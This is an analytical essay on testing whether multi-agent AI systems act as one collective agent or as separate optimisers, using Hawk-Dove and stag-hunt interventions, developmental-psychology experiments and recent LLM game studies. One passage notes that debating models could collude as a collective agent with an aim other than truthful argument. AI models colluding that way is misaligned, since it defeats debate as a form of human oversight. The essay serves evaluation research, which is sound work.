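The actor therefore chooses action 1, as a single agent maximising the reward would. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.38, and both the actor and the single agent switch to action 0. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for every setting of these probabilities, and that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction.

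A standard graphical test for incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any reason to influence the state, although the system plainly does influence it. The one-agent model explains this influence, because the state determines the agent's reward and so gives it an incentive to influence the state. Kenton and colleagues had earlier suggested this model without showing why it was legitimate. The proof assumes that the critic has already learned to predict accurately, so it doesn't apply to the system during training.

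### Changing one payoff in Hawk-Dove

A log in which agent 1 always claims and agent 2 always yields could also come from a single controller that runs both programs and maximises agent 1's payoff. The controller would choose hawk-dove every time, because 3 is the most agent 1 can get. Strictly speaking, this one-agent model fails because the game has other equilibria that the controller would never choose, but an evaluator with one log can't see the equilibria that the agents didn't reach.

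Raising agent 2's payoff for hawk-hawk from −5 to 1, with everything else unchanged, can separate the two explanations. In the computing-time example, agent 2 might get software that saves part of its work after a collision, while agent 1's job still crashes.

| | Agent 2: dove | Agent 2: hawk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1: dove** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1: hawk** | 3, 0 | −5, 1 |

Agent 2 now does better by playing hawk whatever agent 1 does. It gets 3 instead of 2 against a dove, and 1 instead of 0 against a hawk. Agent 1's payoffs haven't changed, so its best response to hawk is still dove. The only equilibrium is dove-hawk, so two separate optimisers should swap roles. The controller has no reason to move, because hawk-dove still gives agent 1 its maximum of 3. If the agents swap roles, the one-agent model is wrong.

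The swap would also count against many other single agents. Take any controller that prefers one outcome to another whenever it gives both agents more. Hawk-hawk gives both of them less than dove-dove, before and after the change, so this controller never chooses it. Nothing has changed in the other three cells, so the controller has no reason to change its choice, whatever weight it gives to each agent. (If it was indifferent between hawk-dove and dove-hawk, it might switch anyway.)

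If the agents don't swap roles, the result is harder to interpret, because an agent that always yields never has a collision and so may not find out that its penalty for collisions has dropped. The evaluator has to make sure that agent 2 knows about the change, and also has to include agent 2's payoffs in the one-agent model from the start. The definition only tests interventions that ω covers, and a model without those payoffs can't be used to predict the effect of changing them.

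### Ruling out a collective agent

Sometimes an evaluator can rule out a collective agent without trying every intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues consider a decision in the simple model that corresponds to several variables in the detailed one. They prove that in a strong abstraction this decision can't be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- The mechanisms behind those variables are fixed, whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
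- The translation of the decision's inputs loses no information, so different inputs in the detailed model remain different in the simple one.

Two programs that take turns by the clock, regardless of the payoffs, meet the first condition. Programs with fixed policies can't be responsive as a group, provided the translation into the simple model is faithful. The second condition matters because a coarse translation can make fixed policies look responsive. Suppose two programs always share the block when demand is low in the morning and never share it when demand is low in the evening. If the simple model records only "low demand", a shift from mornings to evenings will look like a change of policy.

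Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with AI debate, a safety method in which two models argue against each other. The method could fail if the debaters formed a collective agent with some aim other than truthful argument. But most AI agents worth worrying about respond to their circumstances, so the proposition's first condition will often fail, and then the proposition doesn't show whether the agents form a collective agent.

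### Voters and countries

When a one-agent model is only approximately right, an evaluator can measure how well it predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary by citizen. The interventions lower *a* for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

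The detailed model produces a Nash equilibrium among all the citizens. The simple model treats each country as one agent with the utility Aq − Bq² − DQ². Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the country's best choice, q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in A/B, and tested it on 500 new ones. The baseline always predicted the pre-intervention pollution levels.

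They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting each citizen's best choice, and the country adopts the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. The other two rules were median voting and random dictator, in which a randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

| | VCG | Median voting | Random dictator |
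| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Error of one-agent model** | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| **Error of baseline** | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| **Improvement on baseline** | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

For VCG, the one-agent model is exactly right in theory, because the citizens' utilities add up to a function of the same form. The remaining error comes from the learned translation. Median voting has no such guarantee, but the model still predicts it well. Under a random dictator, each country acts as one of its citizens would, but that citizen changes with each draw, so no stable set of preferences predicts the country's actions.

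The percentages measure how much a one-agent model helps with these interventions compared with this baseline, so they are not a general scale of collective agency. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simple assumptions over realistic ones.

### Acting jointly and being one agent

The VCG countries come close to being ideal collective agents, yet their citizens needn't be acting together in the sense of Bratman, Gilbert, or Gold and Sugden. Each citizen can report honestly just because that is their best response. No one has to intend the country's choice, owe the others anything, or reason as a member of a team. The same is true of the actor and the critic. A group can therefore behave as one agent because its members are in equilibrium, if the rules of their interaction make their separate choices serve a consistent objective.

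Agents can act jointly without forming a collective agent. If two computing agents agree to take turns and then each follow a timer, they carry out a joint plan, but the pair doesn't respond to anything while the timers run. Partners can also keep separate interests. Suppose the agents agreed that agent 1 should have the block, and agent 2 then gets the software that reduces its losses from collisions. Agent 2 might use its stronger position to ask to swap roles, and agent 1 might accept. The swap would match the equilibrium prediction even though the agents agreed to it. A role swap after the payoff intervention is therefore evidence against a single agent with a fixed objective, but it doesn't show that the agents act separately.

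A philosopher could object that a group isn't an agent just because its behaviour can be predicted. Christian List and Philip Pettit, for example, hold that a group agent needs states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both. The values of A, B and D for a country in the simulation make a formula fit, but nothing in the country has to represent them. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that agency may involve more than rational, goal-directed behaviour.

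The objection is strong when the question is whether a group meant to do what it did or is responsible for it, but it matters much less when an operator wants to know what the group will do next. Suppose a model that treats two programs as one agent has correctly predicted, over many interventions, that they will shift work to whichever of them the operator isn't penalising. The operator should then expect the next penalty to fail in the same way, whether or not the pair really is an agent. The operator shouldn't extend that confidence to kinds of intervention on which the model hasn't been tested.

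## Designing a test that separates the two

Most of the work of designing a test comes before anyone runs the agents.

1. Write down each agent's options and payoffs. The options include everything the agent can do besides the main choice, such as sending a message, helping or leaving.
2. Compute every equilibrium, including those that repeated play makes possible.
3. State what the agents would do if they were acting together, under the chosen criterion.
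4. Keep only the situations where steps 2 and 3 give different predictions, and drop or redesign the rest.

The payoffs in step 1 have to be the ones the agents act on. *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro on Hawk-Dove and two other games, and found that both made logical errors about the payoffs. An agent that shares because it misread the table isn't cooperating. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but it's easy to ask an agent a few questions about the table first.

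In step 2, telling the agents which round is the last isn't enough to deal with repeated play in Hawk-Dove. Suppose there are two rounds and the agents care about both equally. They share in round 1 and mix independently in round 2, unless exactly one of them claimed everything in round 1, in which case that agent plays dove in round 2 and the other plays hawk. Sharing in round 1 then brings each agent 2 + 5/3, or about 3.67, while claiming everything brings 3 + 0. So self-interested agents can share in round 1 even though both know when the game ends. This problem is absent only in the last round or in a single meeting between agents that won't meet again.

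Step 3 can show that a game is unsuitable for detecting team reasoning. In Mensfelt and colleagues' version of Hawk-Dove, a hawk that meets a dove gets 5 and the dove gets 1, while two doves get 3 each. Both outcomes total 6, so a team that maximises the total has no reason to prefer either. This didn't matter for their study, which checked the models' logic, but an evaluator who used the same payoffs couldn't tell from the choices whether the models were reasoning as a team.

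### Hi-Lo, Hawk-Dove and fear

Hi-Lo fails at step 4, because team reasoners and separate optimisers can both play high, and in the experiment described earlier nearly everyone did.

A single round of Hawk-Dove separates the two more clearly. A team that maximises the total always shares, while self-interested agents with accurate expectations can share in at most 5/7 of single encounters. The best symmetric signal reaches this rate, and an asymmetric signal can't exceed it, because each agent will grab unless it faces enough risk of meeting a hawk itself.

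The condition about accurate expectations matters because two agents that both put the chance of meeting a hawk at 1/4, above the threshold of 1/6, will both back down. The log then shows a peaceful split, even though each agent was only avoiding a fight. An agent that shares when it is nearly certain the other will play dove is much more interesting, because it is passing up a payoff of 3 that it expects to get.

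Beliefs matter even more in a stag hunt, where two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, they get 10 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 7 whatever the other does. An individual reasoner who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability q expects 10q from stag and 7 from hare, so it hunts stag only if q is at least 0.7. Two agents that hunt stag together every day may each be relying only on the other's past choices to predict that it will hunt stag again.

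This stag hunt doesn't separate a self-interested reasoner from a circumspect team reasoner, who allows for the chance that others don't think as "we". Let ω be the probability that a hunter thinks as "we", and suppose hunters who don't think that way hunt hare. A plan for team reasoners to hunt stag gives the pair an average payoff of 10ω² − 7ω + 7, while hunting hare gives 7, so the plan is worthwhile only if ω is at least 0.7. At that point a self-interested reasoner with the same expectations would hunt stag too. An evaluator who doesn't know the agents' beliefs could easily think the game had separated the two.

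To find out what an agent believes, the evaluator can ask it for the probability r that its partner will hunt stag, and reward accuracy. One rule gives a reward of 1 − (1 − r)² if the partner hunts stag and 1 − r² if it doesn't. An agent that believes the probability is 0.6 then expects a reward of 0.76 from reporting 0.6 but only 0.6 from reporting 1, and it expects the most from reporting its true belief. It isn't clear that a language model would try to earn such a reward, so the evaluator should also vary the partner's visible record and check that the reported belief changes with it. Because the question may change the agent's choice, it is safer to ask a separate copy of the agent with the same history.

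### Altruism

An agent can also share because it cares about its partner. Suppose it weights its partner's payoff by v relative to its own. Against a dove, sharing is worth 2 + 2v and claiming is worth 3, so sharing is at least as good once v reaches 1/2. Against a hawk, backing down is always better. An agent with a weight of 1/2 or more can therefore play dove whatever it expects its partner to do, without reasoning about what "we" should do.

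Gold considers this a general problem in testing team reasoning in games where interests conflict. People who identify with a group tend to like its members more and to expect more cooperation from them. Either effect can produce cooperation without team reasoning, and Gold sees no clear way to measure which of the three is responsible. She thinks pure coordination games such as Hi-Lo are better in this respect, because both players get the same payoff in every outcome and so altruism changes nothing. But success is least informative in those games.

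An evaluator who controls the payoffs can partly solve this problem by reducing the penalty for fighting and raising the prize for claiming alone. These changes make the conditions for the rival explanations harder to meet, while a team that maximises the total payoff still shares.

| | Original Hawk-Dove | Redesigned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff for claiming against a dove | 3 | 3.9 |
| Payoff for each agent in a fight | −5 | −1 |
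| Most often that self-interested agents with accurate expectations can share | 71% | 21% |
| Chance of meeting a hawk above which fear explains dove | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Weight on the partner's payoff from which altruism explains sharing | 0.5 | 0.95 |

In the redesigned game, sharing still totals 4, against 3.9 for a one-sided outcome. An agent that shares there is either very fearful, almost as concerned for its partner as for itself, or doing something that looks a lot like team reasoning. (It could also be applying a rule such as "always split evenly", which its training may have given it.)

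A second control removes the partner's choice, so the agent alone decides whether it gets 3 and its partner gets nothing, or both get 2. If it takes the 3 but shares in Hawk-Dove when it expects its partner to play dove, a fixed concern for its partner's payoff can't explain the sharing. If it chooses 2 each, the result is ambiguous, because either that concern or team reasoning could explain the choice.

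Even with these controls, agents' choices are better evidence against self-interest than for any particular alternative. They also don't show whether agents meet Bratman's or Gilbert's criterion, because both concern how agents treat each other when something goes wrong. The evaluator has to cause a problem to test those criteria.

### Blocking the partner

On Bratman's account, agents that share an intention have a reason to help each other when one gets stuck. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, ran a related test on 32 children, aged 18 or 24 months. Each child did four activities with an adult that each took two people. In one, a person had to push up a cylinder and hold it there while the other took out a toy from the far side. Partway through an activity, the adult stopped and looked at the child for 15 seconds without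 responding. Every child tried at least once to bring him back, by pointing at the apparatus, pushing it towards him or speaking to him. On average, they did this in 60% of interruptions at 18 months and 64% at 24 months.

Three young chimpanzees, all raised by humans, did similar activities with a familiar caretaker. Over 22 interruptions, they gave up on the task 8 times, tried to do it alone 11 times and waited 3 times. They never signalled to the caretaker to resume. Warneken and colleagues concluded that the children, unlike the chimpanzees, had formed a shared goal. They acknowledged that they couldn't reliably tell where the chimpanzees were looking, so they might have missed a glance that served as a request.

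The children's behaviour has a less flattering explanation, which the researchers couldn't fully rule out. A child who needs the adult in order to get the toy may treat him as a "social tool" that has stopped working, and try to switch it back on. Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012), in *Collaborative partner or social tool*, accepted that re-engagement alone was weak evidence and designed an experiment to deal with the objection. They changed two things:

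- In half of the activities the child needed the adult. In the other half the child could carry on alone, for example by rolling a toy train down one ramp while the adult rolled another down a second ramp.
- The adult stopped either because she was unable to continue, having dropped her train by accident, or because she was unwilling to, and put it down on purpose.

If a child sees the adult only as a tool, the child should encourage her mainly when she is needed, and her reason for stopping shouldn't matter. In the first experiment, 24 children aged 27 months encouraged her in 34% of interruptions when they needed her and 31% when they didn't, which wasn't a significant difference. They encouraged her in 39% of interruptions when she was unable to continue and 26% when she was unwilling. Children aged 21 months showed the same pattern.

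The first comparison counts against the tool explanation. The second result would be expected if children think the adult still wants to play, but also if they like to help people in difficulty. To separate these two explanations, the first experiment would have needed a struggling adult who had not been playing with the child.

The test needs that control because helping outside joint action is common. In *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) found that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, regardless of whether they were rewarded or helping took extra effort. So helping a stranger doesn't require a shared goal, even when it takes extra effort. The contrast between the species has also become less clear. According to *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*,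 recent studies show bonobos and chimpanzees re-engaging members of their own species when something interrupts a natural joint activity.

To test the computing agents, an evaluator can stall one agent's job in the final encounter and let the other agent restart it, which lowers the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raises its partner's by 2. A purely self-interested agent won't help, but one that gives its partner's payoff a weight of just over 0.05 will, so even slight altruism could explain the help. The evaluator should then give the agent the same chance to help an outsider with a stalled job. If it helps only its partner, that is better evidence that the joint task matters. The test should also include cases in which the agent no longer needs its partner, and cases in which the partner cancelled its own job instead of losing it to a fault. If an agent prompts its partner only when it needs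 something from it, we can explain its behavior by saying it uses the partner as a tool.

### Changing one part of the plan

An evaluator can test whether agents keep their sub-plans compatible, as Bratman requires, by changing one detail so that the adjustment with the highest reward for one agent would stop its partner from doing its part. Suppose agent 2's usual hour is no longer available. It can move its job to an hour that gives it a reward of 5 but prevents agent 1's job from finishing, or to an hour that gives each of them 4. A separate optimiser would choose the first hour, but a partner should reject it, even if agent 1 would never find out why its job failed.

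An agent that weighted its partner's payoff at 1/4 or more would also choose 4 each, so this test again needs the comparison with an outsider. A useful variation is to tell only agent 2 about the change. If agent 1 is about to start work that no longer fits, agent 2 has a reason to warn it if they are partners, but if agent 2 is optimising separately, it has a reason only if agent 1's failure would harm agent 2 too.

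### Offering a way out

To test for joint action as the commitment accounts describe it, the evaluator can give one agent a reason to leave. The evaluator offers that agent a task with a higher reward than the joint one and deducts a little reward for messaging its partner. If the partner can't retaliate, an agent that is only maximising its own reward will leave without sending a message. On Gilbert's account, a committed agent should ask its partner to release it. On Levesque and colleagues' definition, it may leave only if the agents' original reason for having the goal allowed for better offers, and it must then tell its partner.

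Gräfenhain and others tried a similar test with children in 2009. As Warneken and colleagues describe the findings, three-year-olds who had explicitly agreed to do something together expected their partner to keep to it, and didn't expect this in the same way without an agreement. When they had to break off themselves, they felt a need to acknowledge it or even apologise. The comparison with children who had made no agreement is useful because a generally polite child would say goodbye in both cases. A language model trained to be courteous may also tell its partner it is stopping in both cases, so doing this is evidence of commitment only if the model does it more often after an agreement than when it was merely working alongside the other agent.

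Another way to tempt an agent to leave is to reward it early. Warneken and colleagues report an experiment in which three-year-olds kept going until both partners had their rewards, even when one accidentally got hers first. In a similar situation, chimpanzees didn't stay committed once they had their own. With the computing agents, the evaluator would have one job finish first, then check whether the agent that owns it still does what the other job requires.

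### Why success says little

The chimpanzees were good at the tasks that produced food. All three succeeded in every trial at reaching in while the caretaker held a door open, and two reliably held the door for her. Someone who recorded only whether the food came out would have had little reason to distinguish them from the children, because the difference appeared when the partner stopped.

Evaluations of AI agents often record only whether the agents completed the task. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) calls success on cooperative tasks "the most direct metric" of coordination. Success is a reasonable measure of how well a group of agents works, but a poor guide to whether they are acting together, because agents that separately pursue the same reward will often succeed too. Suppose, hypothetically, that partners finish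 a task 95% of the time and separate optimisers finish it 90% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds in favour of partnership by 95/90, or about 1.06. If partners restart a stalled job 60% of the time and separate optimisers do so 5% of the time, a single restart multiplies the odds by 12. An evaluator needs some estimate of the real rates before deciding what to measure.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also suggest measuring how consistently agents agree, such as how often members of a hidden team vote together. Agreement has the same weakness, since agents with the same interests tend to vote alike without any plan. Their proposal to use "chaos engineering", which means deliberately delaying or corrupting messages to see whether a system stays reliable, is closer to a perturbation test. An evaluator already injecting these faults could record what each agent does for the agent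 hit by the fault, as well as whether the task still gets done.

### Game experiments on language models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and chicken (also called Hawk-Dove). The models differed little in how well they coordinated, but in the cooperation games the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

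The most useful result here comes from the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt told the models how many rounds there would be, so a self-interested player had no reason to cooperate in round 10, because no later round remained in which the other player could retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and 0% of the time in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round.

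Gemini 3 Pro behaved as one would expect of an agent that cooperates for the sake of later rounds, so the experiment separates the explanations fairly well in its case. Claude Opus 4.6's choices are hard to explain by self-interest in the displayed payoffs. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may just not be inclined to reason back from the end of the game. The last round requires no such reasoning, so the second explanation would mean that the model failed to notice that defecting no longer carries a penalty.

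Claude Opus 4.6 may also simply be copying its opponent's last move in round 10. Across the cooperation games, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If it kept doing this in round 10, and about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9, it would cooperate 57% of the time. Altruism towards those who cooperate, or team reasoning that requires assurance, would also be enough to produce this rate.

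None of this can show joint action, because Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and the other seven frontier models in the experiment played only against fixed strategies, such as a script that copies the opponent's last move. A script has no intention to share, doesn't reason as "we" and can't commit itself to anything. The results describe what one side brings to a game. The other sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, did play each other, but Affonso's measures for those games are also based on choices. (The paper's counts don't quite fit together either. It gives 54,560 trials for one part of the experiment and about 3,300 for the other, but a total of 51,906.)

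The stag hunts and games of chicken have the problem with beliefs described above. Affonso scores the stag hunts by how often the players coordinate and chicken by how often a model takes the risky option. None of the listed measures records what a model expected its opponent to do, so a model that hunted stag because it was 90% sure of its partner would get the same score as one that was only 50% sure. Risk-taking was very low: 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index that covers chicken and three other games. Models that rarely play hawk will often share with each other, and caution alone would explain this.

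Affonso reviews other recent experiments, which found that models' cooperation also depends on the prompt, the stakes and the language of the game. An evaluator who compares two conditions, such as a partner and an outsider, therefore has to keep the wording as similar as possible, or the agents may be responding to the prompt rather than to each other. The easiest improvement to the battery would be to ask each model what it expects the other player to do before the stag hunts and games of chicken. The next easiest would be to add a version in which the other player has no choice to make, which would measure a model's generosity separately from its cooperation.

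## Coordination from shared training, focal points and conventions

Asking an agent what it expects its partner to do doesn't reveal why that expectation is right. Two agents' choices may match because the agents are copies of one model or read the same prompt, because the same option stands out to both, because they have learned a convention, or because a central program directs them. In any of these cases, their choices can match without the agents acting together, and sometimes without either considering the other.

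The same habit can help or hurt. If two copies of a model each need an hour of computing time and both reserve the first free hour on the list, their jobs collide. If their jobs have to run in the same hour because they exchange data, the habit makes the copies appear to coordinate well.

### Matching without trying

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the initial similarity of agents' choices from how much agents adjust that similarity in response to incentives. In the experiments, language models' choices started out very similar, and the models, like people, adjusted when the incentives changed. The models coordinated extremely well on similar actions but were worse than people at keeping their choices different when difference was rewarded. Only the adjustment suggests that agents are trying to coordinate, so an evaluator has to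 measure the initial similarity first.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can coordinate without communicating. They gave models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants had to pick any option, guess what someone else would choose, or coordinate with a partner they couldn't contact. The score is the probability that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1.

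| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The Llama models scored higher than people in the "coordinate" rows, but most of their matching was already present when they were only asked to pick. Their scores rose from "pick" to "coordinate" by only 0.22 in Amsterdam and 0.29 in Nottingham, compared with 0.73 and 0.98 for people. On one Nottingham question, whose options included winning money, chocolate or nothing, the models scored 2.80 when picking and 2.71 when coordinating.

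People's gains come largely from focal points, which are options that stand out for reasons other than their payoff. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea to explain how people coordinate without communicating. If two people try to name the same number from 1 to 100, they would match 1% of the time by choosing at random, but many people say 1, 50 or 100, so they match far more often.

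Different options can stand out to people and to models. When offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people trying to match each other's choice picked Florida, while models tended to pick whichever option came first. When Aharon and colleagues asked for the option most unlike the others, models almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. To explain matching on the first option, models often wrote that another model would probably choose it too. That reasoning works only if both see the list in the same order.

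A focal choice doesn't show how the agent reached it. An agent may choose Saturday night over Monday morning because it likes Saturday night better, or because it predicts that its partner will choose Saturday night. A team reasoner might instead look for the rule that would let the pair match most often, since no single combination is best for the team when every match is equally good. In Amsterdam, people matched much more often when coordinating than when guessing what someone else would pick, which suggests that they weren't only predicting when they coordinated. The differences were smaller for the models, so there is little support for saying the same about them.

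### Opposite choices that both seem natural

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested what happens when agents have no shared habit to rely on. In their game Cat & Dog, Alice sees an animal and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns them 10 jointly and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or off as a free signal, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. (Either can also opt out for a small reward.)

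Removing the wall guarantees a payoff of 5. If Bob interprets the signal correctly with probability s and always guesses, the expected payoff from signalling is 10s − 10(1 − s), or 20s − 10. This is more than 5 only if s is above 3/4. Without an agreed code, s is about 1/2 and the expected payoff is about 0.

In one failed round, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but chose "light on" for a cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on" for a dog "the natural convention" and guessed accordingly. Both were trying to earn the joint reward, so their failure isn't evidence that they were acting separately. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded when paired with itself because it used the same arbitrary code every time, so that success isn't evidence that it was more willing to cooperate.

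*Self-play* pairs an agent with itself, while *cross-play* pairs independently developed agents. Hayler and colleagues calculate the cross-play score by averaging the results for both ways of assigning the roles. They also had models write programs to play the game for both players. Even programs that the same model had written on separate occasions often failed to coordinate. Many put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so paired "cat" with "on", although "off" comes before "on" alphabetically. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and so paired "cat" with "off". In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) alphabetically.

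### When copies play each other

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had copies of 13 models play single rounds without communication. They told each copy that its counterpart ran the same model, showed it the payoffs and asked it to maximise its own reward. The two-player games had two to ten actions and were of seven types, including stag hunts, prisoner's dilemmas and chicken. They also rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option wouldn't look like coordination.

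A score of 1 means the best joint outcome, −1 the worst, and 0 the "Nash" baseline. Agents can score above 0 just by playing an equilibrium, because the baseline is the *worst* symmetric equilibrium, meaning the one with the lowest total payoff among those where both agents follow the same strategy. In the Hi-Lo game described earlier, that is a mixed equilibrium in which each agent plays high a third of the time and the total payoff averages 4/3. Low-low and high-high are also equilibria. Low-low has a total payoff of 2, which scores (2 − 4/3)/(4 − 4/3), or 0.25, and high-high has the maximum total of 4, which scores 1.

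Positive scores are more informative in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single round. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods games and "battle of the sexes", where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Most of the 11 smaller open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game.

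Similarity hurt agents when they had to choose different actions. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in these anti-coordination games, close to the worst possible result. Suppose each of two agents chooses between two actions and gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Two copies that independently choose the first action with probability p differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. The baseline is also 1/2, so such copies can't beat it on average.

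GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination games, so something must have distinguished its two copies. It was most likely the player number, since the researchers queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, although they also write that the agents had no player index to break the tie. Two copies can coordinate on different roles if both follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". An evaluator should therefore check whether copies have different numbers, names or start times before concluding that they worked out a division of labour.

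Coordination was much less reliable when two teams of two or three copies played each other. With two actions, eight of the 11 open-weight models scored below the baseline in coordination games, where both teams gain if their actions are close. All 11 beat the baseline in threshold games, which reward the teams only if each has enough members choosing the target action. With three actions, almost all scores fell below the baseline. Only Gemma 4 e4B and DeepSeek-R1 14B still clearly beat it, and they did so only in threshold games. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't run Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna in teams because of the cost, so these results don't show that stronger models would fail.

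### "My copy will choose as I do"

An agent that knows its partner is a copy might reason that they will both choose the same action. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. If the copy is certain to match the agent's choice, cooperating gives the agent 8 and defecting gives it 6. If the copy matches with probability m whichever action the agent takes, cooperating gives 8m on average and defecting gives 6m + 10(1 − m), so cooperating is better when m is above 5/6.

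This is individual reasoning, since the agent compares only its own payoffs, but it isn't an ordinary best response, which would take the other's choice as fixed. A critic would say the copy chooses separately, so defecting gains the agent 2 if the copy cooperates and 6 if the copy defects. Sinishaw and colleagues trace the opposing view to superrationality, in which an agent predicts its counterpart by reasoning about itself.

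An agent is team reasoning only if it asks what the pair should do and then does its part. If both copies cooperate out of habit, without using what they know about each other, their choices are merely correlated. A log in which both copies always cooperate fits any of these explanations.

An evaluator can test why an agent cooperates with a copy of itself by telling it that its partner is instead a different model with the same record of cooperation. An agent that cooperated only because a copy would mirror its choice now has a reason to defect. A team reasoner should still cooperate if it believes that the new partner also reasons about what "we" should do. An agent acting out of habit may cooperate even with a partner that chooses by coin toss.

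Sinishaw and colleagues gave every model the information about copies, so their scores can't show whether it helped. Hayler and colleagues varied it by adding a sentence to Cat & Dog that said the partner was an identical instance, and coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. It behaved as if its copy would understand the signal, but had no consistent code for the copy to share. Believing that they think alike can therefore lead copies to rely on agreement that doesn't exist.

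### Conventions

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn a code instead of guessing one. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of such conventions in 1969. Roughly, a regular way of behaving in a recurring situation is a convention if:

- everyone follows it,
- everyone expects the others to follow it,
- everyone prefers to follow it, and prefers that the others do too, as long as the rest do, and
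- another regularity would have worked if everyone had followed that instead.

All this must be common knowledge. No agreement is needed, because each person can learn what to expect from seeing what the others have done before.

A convention is a Nash equilibrium because no one gains by abandoning it alone. If everyone else drives on the right, driving on the left is dangerous. Lewis also requires each follower to want the others to conform. The one-sided pattern in Hawk-Dove fails this condition because the agent that yields would be better off if the other agent yielded too.

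Following a convention isn't joint action, even if everyone wants to keep the convention. Drivers who keep right are coordinating, but as Cohen and Levesque point out, ordinary traffic isn't a team. The agents would also have to meet the evaluator's criterion for joint action, such as intending the result together or owing one another notice before they stop. Correcting a partner's mistake is weak evidence of joint action, because in a coordination game the correcting agent benefits too. A better test would introduce a newcomer that the agent will meet only once and that will then work with others. If the agent gives up some reward to teach the newcomer the convention, it may care whether the group can coordinate. Altruism towards the newcomer could also explain the help, so this test also needs the comparison with an outsider.

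### A convention among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) shows that a convention can form among agents that know very little. In each population, copies of one model met in random pairs, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its last five encounters, and the prompt described a game against a single partner, without mentioning a population.

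With three of the four models, populations of 24 agents settled on one letter by round 15, where rounds measure time adjusted for population size. Llama 2 populations took longer. In further runs with Llama 3, populations of up to 200 agents reached consensus at a similar speed. No central program was involved. In a two-letter version, Llama 3.1 agents nearly always repeated a choice that had just succeeded and switched after a failure.

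The agents can hardly have been pursuing a population-wide convention, because they didn't know there was a population. It is also doubtful that the two agents in a pair were acting as partners, since the prompt asked each agent to maximise its own points, and the researchers report that agents sometimes accepted a loss to lower their partner's score.

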